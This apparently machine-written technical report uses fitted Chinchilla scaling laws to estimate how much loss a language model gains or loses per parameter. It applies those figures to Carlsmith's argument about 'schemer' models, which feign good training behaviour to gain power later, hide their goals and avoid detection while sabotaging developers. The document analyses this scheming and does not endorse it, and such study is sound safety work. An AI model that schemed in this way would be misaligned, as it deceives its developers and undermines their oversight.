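# The marginal loss value of a parameter in frontier language models, estimated from fitted scaling laws

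## The question and the loss curves used to answer it

A scaling law for language models is a formula that estimates a model's prediction error on text from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Researchers train many models and fit a curve to the results. They measure size by the number of parameters, which are the weights that training adjusts. The slope of the curve with respect to parameter count gives the marginal loss value of a parameter, the fall in prediction error that one more parameter would bring to a model of a given size.

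Developers use scaling laws mainly to decide how large a model to build, but the value of a single parameter also matters to a debate about hidden goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether ordinary training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training because doing so helps it gain power later. A schemer needs machinery that other models may lack, such as the reasoning that connects a distant goal to good behaviour now. If that machinery occupies parameters that do nothing to lower the loss, a model without it could use those parameters to lower the loss further. Training would then push against the hidden goal, and the strength of that push would depend on how much the parameters could reduce the loss.

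### Parameters as a budget

Arguments about which models a training process favours often appeal to simplicity, and Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger measures the simplicity of an algorithm inside a neural network by the length of the program that would reproduce it in ordinary code. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity". He prefers "parameter simplicity", by which an algorithm is simpler if it uses fewer of the network's parameters, because parameters are a resource that training certainly has to work with. He concedes that this notion is hazy and leaves open how to measure it.

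Simplicity could influence the outcome of training in two ways. In what Carlsmith calls the "contributors to reward" frame, simplicity matters only through its effect on performance. A simpler goal takes fewer parameters to store, which frees up parameters that can be used to increase reward elsewhere. In the "extra criteria" frame, training favors simple algorithms even when they perform no better. A scaling law is relevant only to the first frame, which Carlsmith finds more compelling. It applies most directly to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, because high reward there means low loss.

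Carlsmith uses this accounting to ask how much simpler a schemer's goal could be than a goal like honesty. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to play along in training, so training could settle on whichever of them takes the least capacity to represent. A model that sincerely aims to be honest and helpful has to represent those particular aims. The possible saving is therefore the capacity needed to represent a goal like honesty, minus the capacity needed for the simplest goal available to a schemer.

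Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on that saving using GPT-4, which is assumed to have on the order of a trillion parameters and evidently represents a very large number of human concepts. If at most 1% of such a model's capacity, or 10 billion parameters, goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and the model represents at least 10,000 of them, then each concept uses at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would save at most 999,999, roughly one millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers the estimate quite conservative, though both inputs are assumptions. With 10% of capacity and 1,000 concepts, the same calculation gives 100 million parameters per concept, or one ten-thousandth of the model.

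Even the million probably overstates the difference, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to play along with what its trainers reward. Carlsmith estimates how many extra parameters it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal, using a toy picture in which the goal is a pointer to an entry in the model's stock of concepts. If the stock holds 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, then 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an ordinary concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the concept that needs the fewest. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on this picture, so the 50 is best taken as an illustration of how small the difference might be.

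These calculations cover the parameters a schemer saves in representing its goal, but the same loss value per parameter would apply to any it needs for extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal and check whether the time to act has come. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith treats this reasoning mainly as extra computation time. He notes that it may also take up parameters but doesn't estimate how many.

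Carlsmith comes closest to weighing the two sides by comparing percentages. If a network can perform just under 10,000 sequential steps on each input, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, the schemer uses about 0.1% of its available computation on scheming and saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange for the saving in parameters to outweigh the extra computation, and adds that both could easily be lost in the noise of other training choices. But the two percentages are of different quantities, so comparing them properly requires a common unit. Carlsmith invites readers who know more about model architectures to attempt a more rigorous version.

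Loss is the natural unit because pretraining reduces it. Carlsmith's argument gives shares of capacity but doesn't convert them into loss. A scaling law can make that conversion, at least for parameters.

### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, taken over text it has not seen before:

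L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and at one tenth the loss would be 2.30. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

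A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text and vocabulary it was measured with. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their formulas depend on how they split text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. When the text and vocabulary are fixed, however, loss is precise enough to compare models, and frontier developers still rely on it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI published its own record alongside the argument. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the record covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code.

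Papers differ on whether the parameter count, N, includes the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the trend in the loss was cleaner without them. For a standard transformer, the usual architecture of language models, their count is roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the network's width. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.47 billion parameters, and its token embeddings would add about 80 million. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) includes the embeddings. The choice matters little for large models, where embeddings are a small share of the total.

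D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used less text in each run than the corpus contained. They could therefore use the smoothed training loss to estimate the loss on unseen text, since a model can't have memorised a passage before being trained on it.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes, and a simple rule ties it to N and D:

C ≈ 6ND

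To process one token, the network uses each of its N weights in one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change takes about 4N more. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this rule against a more detailed count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's figure.

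With compute fixed, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes two ways to choose the wrong model size. A model too small for its data is capacity-limited, and more text mostly repeats patterns it cannot fully represent. If the model is too large, it is data-limited, and its additional parameters remain undertrained. Training is compute-optimal when the split between N and D gives the lowest loss for the compute used.

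Hoffmann and colleagues showed that existing models were far from that split. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Their analysis implied that the same compute would have produced a better model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

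### The Chinchilla formula

The same work produced the formula that most later estimates start from:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants E, A, B, α and β are all positive, and researchers estimate them from training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. No predictor can achieve a lower loss, because many sentences could continue in more than one way. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text.

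The middle term, A/N^α, is the loss due to the model's finite size. Hoffmann and colleagues derive it by considering how far the loss of a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters would lie above E. Only this term matters for the value of a parameter, since N appears nowhere else in the formula. Each doubling of N multiplies the term by the same factor, 2^−α, so it shrinks more and more slowly as N grows. When α is small, as it usually is for language models, even a large increase in size removes only a modest amount of loss.

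The last term, B/D^β, is the loss added because a real model trains on only a sample of text and for a limited number of steps, and so falls short of the ideal transformer of its size. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that this shortfall depends on D alone, arguing that the speed at which the usual training methods converge should not depend on the number of parameters. Under this assumption, which other formulas drop, adding a parameter to a model lowers its loss by the same amount however much text it trains on.

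The formula also gives compute-optimal training an exact condition. If C = 6ND is fixed, the loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in data. With compute fixed, increasing one means reducing the other, so trading between them can't lower the loss any further. Solving for N gives a best model size that grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) sets out. If α and β are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

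### How researchers fit the formula

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides scaling-law estimation into four stages: choosing which models to train, training them, measuring their losses, and fitting a curve to the measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the parameter updates shrink, to the length of each run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length throughout, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this gave short runs higher losses than a matched schedule would have.

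In the last stage, a computer searches for the five constants that bring the formula's predictions closest to the observed losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, so that a 1% error counts the same at a high loss as at a low one. They measured error with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few failed runs don't distort the whole fit. Because the search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure on data reconstructed from a published figure and got different constants.

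Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size in two other ways, without fitting the full formula. In one, they trained models of several sizes with the same compute and looked for the size with the lowest loss. This is enough to choose a model size, but it gives only the exponents of the compute-optimal split, which depend on the ratio of α to β. Calculating the marginal loss value of a parameter requires A and α themselves, which come from the fitted formula.

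The estimate also depends on extrapolation, because a trillion-parameter model is about 60 times larger than the largest model in the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ across ranges of scale, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature at high compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei add that two fits can match the same small models almost equally well and still diverge widely at larger scales. Chinchilla's success supports the recommended balance of parameters and data at 70 billion parameters, but it is a weaker check on the slope at a trillion, which is needed to convert Carlsmith's shares of capacity into nats.

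## Calculating the loss cost of diverting a share of the parameters

If some of a model's parameters serve only a hidden goal, the model should predict text about as well as a smaller model that has only the remaining parameters and was trained on the same tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss for each size, and the difference is the increase in loss caused by the diversion. The increases below were calculated for this report from published coefficients and have not been measured in a training run. The calculations also assume that diverted parameters contribute nothing to prediction, although in a real network one parameter can serve several functions.

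### From the formula to a cost

Only the middle term of the Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, contains N. To find how this size term changes when the model gains a parameter, write it as A × N^(−α) and differentiate with respect to N. The exponent comes down as a factor and drops by one:

dL/dN = −αA × N^(−α−1)

The minus sign means that the loss falls as N rises. Without it, the expression is the marginal loss value of a parameter:

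marginal loss value = αA/N^(α+1)

Multiplying this value by the number of diverted parameters gives a good estimate when they are a small share of the model. For a large share the estimate is too low, because each parameter taken away makes the next one more valuable. The exact cost comes from comparing the two sizes directly. If a fraction f of the parameters goes to something other than prediction, (1−f)N remain, and the loss rises by

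A/((1−f)N)^α − A/N^α = (A/N^α) × ((1−f)^(−α) − 1)

The first factor is the size term. The second is the proportion by which that term grows, which depends only on f and α.

When f is small, (1−f)^(−α) is close to 1 + αf, so the cost is close to

fαA/N^α

This approximation is the marginal value multiplied by the number of diverted parameters, fN. The next term in the expansion is α(α+1)f²/2, so the approximation underestimates the cost by a fraction of about (α+1)f/2. With α near 0.35, that is roughly two thirds of f. For a diversion of 1% of a model, the estimate is therefore about 0.7% too low, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

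E, B, β and D have all dropped out, so for a model of a given size, A and α alone determine the cost.

### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test case because Meta published both its size and the amount of data it was trained on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 operations of training compute, which agrees with the 6ND rule. The model is also dense, meaning it uses every parameter to process every token. Many other large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is less obvious which parameter count to use in the formula.

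The coefficients come from Besiroglu and colleagues, whose refit corrected an error in the original optimisation:

E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658

The calculation for N = 4.05 × 10^11 takes four steps:

N^α = (4.05 × 10^11)^0.3478 ≈ 10,891

A/N^α = 482.01/10,891 ≈ 0.04426

αA/N^α = 0.3478 × 0.04426 ≈ 0.01539

αA/N^(α+1) = 0.01539/(4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 3.80 × 10^−14

The last figure is the marginal loss value of a parameter, in nats per token. The second figure is the size term, which limits how much extra parameters can lower the loss. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have a loss only 0.044 nats lower.

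The exact increase in loss from diverting a share f of the parameters is the size term multiplied by [(1−f)^(−α) − 1]. The last column gives the approximation, f × 0.01539.

| Share diverted | Parameters diverted | (1−f)^(−α) − 1 | Exact cost (nats per token) | Approximate cost (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 202.5 billion | 0.2726 | 0.0121 | 0.0077 |
| 10% | 40.5 billion | 0.0373 | 0.00165 | 0.00154 |
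| 1% | 4.05 billion | 0.00350 | 0.000155 | 0.000154 |
| 0.1% | 405 million | 0.000348 | 0.0000154 | 0.0000154 |

The columns nearly agree for the two smallest shares, but for half the model the approximation is 36% too low. It assigns all 202.5 billion parameters the value of the first one removed, although once half the parameters have been removed, the next one is worth about 2.5 times as much. For the same reason, doubling the model would reduce loss by only 0.0095 nats, compared with the 0.0121 nats that halving it would add.

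For the whole model, the formula predicts a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0443 + 0.0311, or about 1.893 nats per token, where the last term comes from the data. This does not predict the loss Meta recorded, because the coefficients are specific to the text and vocabulary of the Chinchilla runs. That vocabulary had about 32,000 entries, while Llama 3.1's has 128,000. The table therefore estimates the increase in loss for a model of Llama's size trained on the same number of tokens as Llama, but from the Chinchilla team's text.

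It also relies on a long extrapolation, since 405 billion parameters is 25 times the size of the largest model in the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicts losses less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted run grows.

Uncertainty about the parameter counts in the original data matters less. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the counts published for the Chinchilla runs differ by as much as 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They repeated the fit with each set of counts, and with a third set from an adjusted formula, and none of the five constants changed significantly.

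If every parameter count in the fit were too high by the same factor c, the fitted A would be c^α times as large and α would stay the same. For a target model counted in the same way, A/N^α would then be unchanged, and so would the loss increase from diverting a given percentage of the parameters. The estimated value of a single parameter would be divided by c, because the same total would be spread over c times as many parameters. If the factor varied with model size, the error would be more serious because it would also change α.

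### How the cost changes with model size

The same steps give the following values for models of 70 billion and a trillion parameters.

| Parameters | Size term, A/N^α (nats) | Value of one parameter (nats per token) | Cost of diverting 1% (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.0815 | 4.05 × 10^−13 | 0.000285 |
| 405 billion | 0.0443 | 3.80 × 10^−14 | 0.000155 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0323 | 1.12 × 10^−14 | 0.000113 |

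Between the first row and the last, the value of one parameter falls by a factor of 36, but the cost of diverting 1% of the parameters falls by a factor of only 2.5. The cost of diverting 1% is proportional to 1/N^α, because the size term of the loss shrinks at that rate as the model grows. The value of one parameter is proportional to 1/N^(α+1), which has an extra factor of 1/N because one parameter is a smaller share of a larger model.

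One percent of a 70-billion-parameter model is 700 million parameters, while one percent of a trillion-parameter model is 10 billion. When the diverted share is a fixed percentage, this growth in the number of parameters exactly offsets the 1/N factor in the value of each one, so the added loss falls only as fast as the size term, which declines slowly. With α = 0.3478, making a model ten times larger cuts the value of each parameter by a factor of 22 and the loss added by diverting a fixed share by a factor of 2.2. Halving that added loss would require a model about 7.3 times as large.

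The decline would be faster if α were higher. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical work on two-layer networks in which the size term is inversely proportional to the square root of N. With α = 0.5, a tenfold increase in size would reduce the loss added by diverting a fixed share of the parameters by a factor of 3.2.

Anyone making an argument about hidden goals therefore has to specify whether the machinery for them needs a fixed number of parameters or a fixed share of the model. If it needs a fixed number, the loss penalty soon becomes tiny as models grow, but most of the penalty remains if the machinery grows in proportion to the model, perhaps because a more capable model must reason about more situations.

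### The cost of Carlsmith's parameter counts

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal saves a schemer at most about a million parameters in a model of about a trillion, or about 50 if the goal only points to a concept the model already has. These estimates are fixed numbers rather than shares of the model's parameters.

For N = 10^12, the steps are:

N^α = (10^12)^0.3478 ≈ 14,914

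A/N^α = 482.01/14,914 ≈ 0.03232

αA/N^α = 0.3478 × 0.03232 ≈ 0.01124

αA/N^(α+1) = 0.01124/10^12 ≈ 1.12 × 10^−14

These counts are such small shares of the model that the approximate formula's error is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. A million parameters lower the loss by about 1.1 × 10^−8 nats per token, and 50 parameters by about 5.6 × 10^−13. Even under the looser assumptions that gave 100 million parameters per concept, the reduction is only 1.1 × 10^−6 nats per token, about a hundredth of the increase from diverting 1% of the model.

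These figures are advantages for the schemer, and any parameters it needs for extra reasoning count against it at the same rate. Within one model, a schemer therefore has a net parameter advantage if its extra reasoning uses fewer parameters than its simpler goal saves, however much each parameter reduces the loss. Converting parameters into nats only gives the size of the advantage or penalty.

It also allows a rough version of Carlsmith's comparison between 0.1% of a model's sequential computation and 0.0001% of its parameters. If the ten extra steps of reasoning, out of 10,000, took up the full width of the network while they ran, they would occupy about 0.1% of its weights and raise the loss by 1.1 × 10^−5 nats. That is a thousand times the reduction in loss from saving a million parameters, the larger of Carlsmith's two savings. The assumption is close to a worst case for the schemer,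 since a short piece of reasoning need not fill the whole width. But the reasoning would have to use less than a thousandth of the width for that saving to outweigh it.

### Parameters, data and compute at the optimum

One way to judge the size of a loss increase such as 0.000155 nats is to find what other changes would produce the same increase. The formula gives an exact comparison for a compute-optimal model.

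Removing 1% of the parameters raises the loss by about 1% of αA/N^α, and removing 1% of the training tokens raises it by about 1% of βB/D^β. At the optimum these increases are equal. Since C = 6ND, the developer can cut compute by 1% by using 1% fewer parameters, 1% fewer tokens or half a percent less of each, and for a cut this small, all three raise the loss by that same amount.

For the compute that Meta used, the corrected coefficients put the optimum at about 618 billion parameters and 10.2 trillion tokens. The size term there is 0.0382 and the data term is 0.0363, and each multiplied by its exponent is 0.0133. Calculated exactly, the loss rises by 0.000134 nats when 1% of the parameters, the tokens or the compute is lost.

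Diverting 1% of a compute-optimal model's parameters raises the loss about as much as throwing away 1% of the training compute. The diversion saves no compute, because every training token still passes through the diverted parameters. A developer who instead builds a model 1% smaller can use the saved compute to train on 1% more text, which barely changes the loss near the optimum.

It is less clear whether Llama 3.1 405B is at its optimum. Meta fitted its own scaling law to models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and this law put the optimum at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used. By that law, the equality approximately holds for Llama. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, however, a 405-billion-parameter model is compute-optimal at 6.8 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter. Meta used 38.5 per parameter, about 2.3 times as many.

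The two laws describe different text and vocabularies, so they need not agree. Their disagreement barely changes the predicted loss: moving from Meta's split to the Chinchilla optimum with the same compute would lower it by about 0.0008 nats. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* likewise notes that the curve of loss against model size flattens around its minimum as compute grows.

### Models trained on more tokens than the optimum

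Developers often deliberately go well past the optimum because, as Besiroglu and colleagues explain, a smaller model trained for longer is usually cheaper to serve than a compute-optimal one with the same loss. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the number of training tokens per parameter for 257 base models, which have only been pretrained. The median was 210 for dense models with 10 to 100 billion parameters and 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

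In these models, an additional token has lost much of its value, while the value of a parameter is the same as it would be at the optimum for that size. A 1% loss of parameters therefore costs more than a 1% loss of data. If D* is the number of tokens at which a model of the same size would be compute-optimal, the ratio between the two costs is

(αA/N^α)/(βB/D^β) = (D/D*)^β

This follows because, by the definition of D*, the size side equals βB/(D*)^β. The ratio stays moderate even when a model trains on far more text than the optimum, because of the exponent.

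For example, Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size and training data of AI models. By the corrected coefficients, a model of that size is compute-optimal at about 1.3 trillion tokens, so D/D* is 11.6 and the ratio is 11.6^0.3658, or about 2.45. The table compares Llama 3 70B with the larger Llama and with the compute-optimal model described above.

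| Model | Tokens per parameter | Cost of losing 1% of parameters (nats) | Cost of losing 1% of tokens (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, 618 billion parameters | 17 | 0.000134 | 0.000134 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38.5 | 0.000155 | 0.000115 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 0.000285 | 0.000116 | 2.45 |

To make up for diverting 1% of its parameters, the larger Llama would need about 214 billion more training tokens, an increase of about 1.4%. The smaller one would need about 377 billion more, an increase of about 2.5%. If the developer can only respond by training for longer, training compute rises by the same percentages.

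For a model with 7 billion parameters and the median 1,040 tokens per parameter, the ratio would be about 4.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that recent models with downloadable weights were trained on about 20 times as many tokens per active parameter (those that process a given token) as the Chinchilla optimum. For a dense model that far past its optimum, the formula gives a ratio of about 3.

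In the Chinchilla formula, the number of nats added to the loss by diverting a given share of the parameters depends only on model size. The ratio rises only because data becomes less valuable. Diverting 1% of the parameters adds more loss in Llama 3 70B than in the 405-billion-parameter model because the 70B model is smaller.

### The saving over a whole training set

A value of 3.80 × 10^−14 nats per token is hard to picture, partly because a model processes so many tokens. Multiplying it by the number of training tokens gives the total saving from one parameter over that much text:

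D × αA/N^(α+1) = (1.56 × 10^13) × (3.80 × 10^−14) ≈ 0.59 nats

The saving of 0.59 nats is about 0.86 bits. The Chinchilla formula predicts a finished model's loss on unseen text, so the figure applies to a trained model reading another 15.6 trillion tokens of the same kind, not to the losses recorded during training, which were higher at the start. Because loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the extra parameter makes the whole text about e^0.59, or 1.8, times as probable under the model.

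The product can also be written as (D/N) × αA/N^α, the number of tokens per parameter multiplied by the loss increase per unit of f for a small diversion. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is 38.5 × 0.0154, which again gives 0.59. Only the first factor depends on D, so training a model of a given size on more tokens raises the total without changing the loss increase per token. In Llama 3 70B, one parameter reduces the total loss over the training set by about 6.1 nats, ten times as much as in the larger model, even though the two were trained on nearly the same amount of text.

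Compute-optimal models have a nearly constant number of tokens per parameter, so the total saving per parameter falls slowly with size, roughly as 1/N^α. With the corrected coefficients, the optimum for a trillion-parameter model is about 16 trillion tokens, over which each parameter saves 0.18 nats. Over the same text, Carlsmith's million parameters would save about 180,000 nats in total, and his 50 would save about 9.

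## How much the answer moves when the same formula is refitted

With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, diverting 1% of a 405-billion-parameter model's parameters raises the loss by about 0.000155 nats per token. That figure depends on only two of the coefficients, A and α, both from one fit to one set of training runs. Several teams have refitted the formula to those runs or to others and got different coefficients.

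The size slope, αA/N^α, is the number to compare between fits. It is the fall in loss per unit increase in ln N, so multiplying it by a small fraction of parameters diverted gives the resulting rise in loss. Multiplying the data slope, βB/D^β, by a small fraction of training tokens lost gives the rise in loss from having less data.

### Errors in the original fit

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the Chinchilla data from a scatter plot in which each point is a training run. A point's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the loss. They converted the plot to a vector format, extracted the coordinates and colours, and matched each colour to the plot's colour scale. The scale has only 256 colours, so each loss is accurate to about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. Their main fit excludes five of these, which had unusually high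 losses and very little training text (less than 0.4 tokens per parameter).

The published coefficients fitted these points badly, mostly because of rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but comments in their paper's source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone increases the data term by about 13%.

The unrounded coefficients were still not the best fit, because Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it. This made the error so small that the optimiser stopped too early. The team confirmed this after the replication appeared.

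The same fault explains the original paper's very narrow confidence intervals. The paper reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. They refitted the formula to 4,000 random resamples of the 240 runs, a method called bootstrapping. Their 80% interval for the same power is about 50 times wider.

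The refit also resolved a contradiction. The original coefficients implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, in line with Hoffmann's two other methods. The corrected coefficients also imply about 20.

### The 405B example with the original coefficients

The printed coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model with 405 billion parameters they give:

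N^α = (4.05 × 10^11)^0.34 ≈ 8,842

A/N^α = 406.4/8,842 ≈ 0.0460

αA/N^α = 0.34 × 0.0460 ≈ 0.0156

The corrected size slope is 0.0154, so the correction changed the value of a parameter by less than 2%. The table also includes the unrounded original coefficients and a refit that keeps the five outlying runs. The data slope is for Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens.

| Fit | E | α | β | Size slope | Data slope | Cost of diverting 1% (nats) |
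|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.0156 | 0.0233 | 0.000157 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.0159 | 0.0204 | 0.000160 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.0154 | 0.0114 | 0.000155 |
| Corrected, outliers kept | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.0158 | 0.0062 | 0.000159 |

The size slope varies by about 3% across the four fits, while the data slope varies almost fourfold. Besiroglu and colleagues found statistically significant differences from the original values in the irreducible loss E and the data exponent β, but not in A, B or α.

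Comparisons between parameters and data therefore change much more between fits than the value of a parameter does. With the printed coefficients, removing 1% of Llama's parameters raises the loss about two thirds as much as removing 1% of its tokens. With the corrected coefficients, it raises the loss 1.35 times as much, and with the outliers kept, about 2.6 times as much.

### The confidence interval for α

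The corrected α is 0.3478 with a standard error of 0.02, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.309 to 0.387. A is estimated at 482 with a standard error of 125. If A stayed at 482 while α varied across its interval, the size slope for the 405B model would range from 0.006 to 0.039.

That range is far too wide, because A and α can't vary independently; when α falls, A has to fall too. With A at 482 and α at 0.309, the formula would overstate the loss of every billion-parameter model by about 0.45 nats, which the runs rule out. The fits to the Chinchilla runs give different values for A and α but nearly the same slope in the middle of the data. At one billion parameters, the slope is between 0.120 and 0.126 in all four fits in the table.

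Besiroglu and colleagues don't publish the correlation between A and α, but holding the slope at one billion parameters fixed gives a reasonable approximation:

size slope at N ≈ 0.124 × (N/10^9)^(−α)

At 405 billion parameters, the interval for α gives a size slope between 0.0122 and 0.0195. Diverting 1% of the parameters therefore raises the loss by between 0.000122 and 0.000196 nats, a range of roughly a quarter either side of the central estimate. At a trillion parameters, the slope is between 0.0086 and 0.0147, with a central value of 0.0112.

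Errors in the parameter counts can change α too, in addition to sampling error. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the formula after adding or subtracting the same number of parameters, from about 4 million to 40 million, for every model. The fitted α ranged from 0.199, with the largest subtraction, to 0.481, with the largest addition. With the slope at one billion parameters held fixed as before, these values give size slopes of about 0.038 and 0.007 for the 405B model.

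The extremes are not realistic errors, since the smallest model in the fit has only about 42 million parameters. But including or leaving out the embeddings changes the counts in a similar way, because embeddings make up a larger share of small models. The loss can't follow an exact power law in both counts, so the choice of count affects the extrapolation even though embeddings are a negligible part of a frontier model.

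### Many fits match the same runs

The agreement in the table is weak evidence that the size slope is right, because all four fits use data from the same experiment. The runs share a text collection, an architecture and a training recipe, and none of the models has more than 16.2 billion parameters. If the recipe worked less well for larger models than for small ones, or if the curve bends at a larger scale, all four fits would share the resulting error. Each row also gives only the best-fitting coefficients, so the table doesn't show whether quite different ones would have matched the runs just as well.

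Mlodozeniec and Frei first ran the standard fitting procedure from a grid of starting guesses and recorded the fitting error of its answer. They then searched for other sets of coefficients with an equal or lower error, and selected the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss for a much larger model, trained with 300 times the largest compute in the data and assuming 20 tokens per parameter. These two predictions form the edges of an envelope.

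They applied this to four sets of runs. Two of them, Chinchilla and Llama 3, come from digitised figures.

| Set of runs | Runs fitted | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 |
| Delphi, an open set of models from the Marin Project | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Apple's models trained on the DCLM web corpus | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 |

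With a grid close to the one Hoffmann and colleagues used, the two extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. Both matched the runs at least as well as the standard procedure's fit.

Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei also developed a method that gives a guaranteed limit on how far a fit is from the best possible one. It divides the space of coefficients into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting error that any point in a box could have, and discards boxes that can't contain a better fit than the best found so far. By this measure, the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. A better optimiser would exclude some of the alternatives, and denser grids generally narrowed the envelopes.

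But better optimisation doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example with ten data points, two fits within 1% of the minimum error still gave compute estimates that differed 74.6-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed that example to be ambiguous by generating the data from a curve whose exponent changes partway along. For the four real datasets, guaranteeing an envelope at such a tight tolerance would have exceeded their computing budget, so they found the edges with a local search. That search can miss more extreme fits, so the true envelopes for the recorded errors may be wider.

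### What the envelopes imply for the value of a parameter

A factor of 146 in compute corresponds to a small difference in loss because loss curves are so flat at this scale. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, starting at 300 times the compute of the largest Chinchilla run in the study, 14 times more compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.05 nats, and 146 times more lowers it by about 0.09.

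The envelopes show that the slope is uncertain. Two fits that match the same runs predict nearly the same loss at the largest of those runs, so if their predictions differ at 300 times that compute, one curve must fall faster in between. But model size and data grow together at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, so the faster fall could come from the size term, the data term or both, and only the size term affects the value of a parameter.

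The factors of 14 to 146 therefore can't be applied to how much the loss rises when parameters are diverted. The same search could find the fits with the highest and lowest size slopes, but Mlodozeniec and Frei bounded only the predicted loss. Their comparison also doesn't reach the largest models. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 times the largest compute in each set corresponds to models of about 30 billion to 310 billion parameters.

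### The irreducible loss and the exponent

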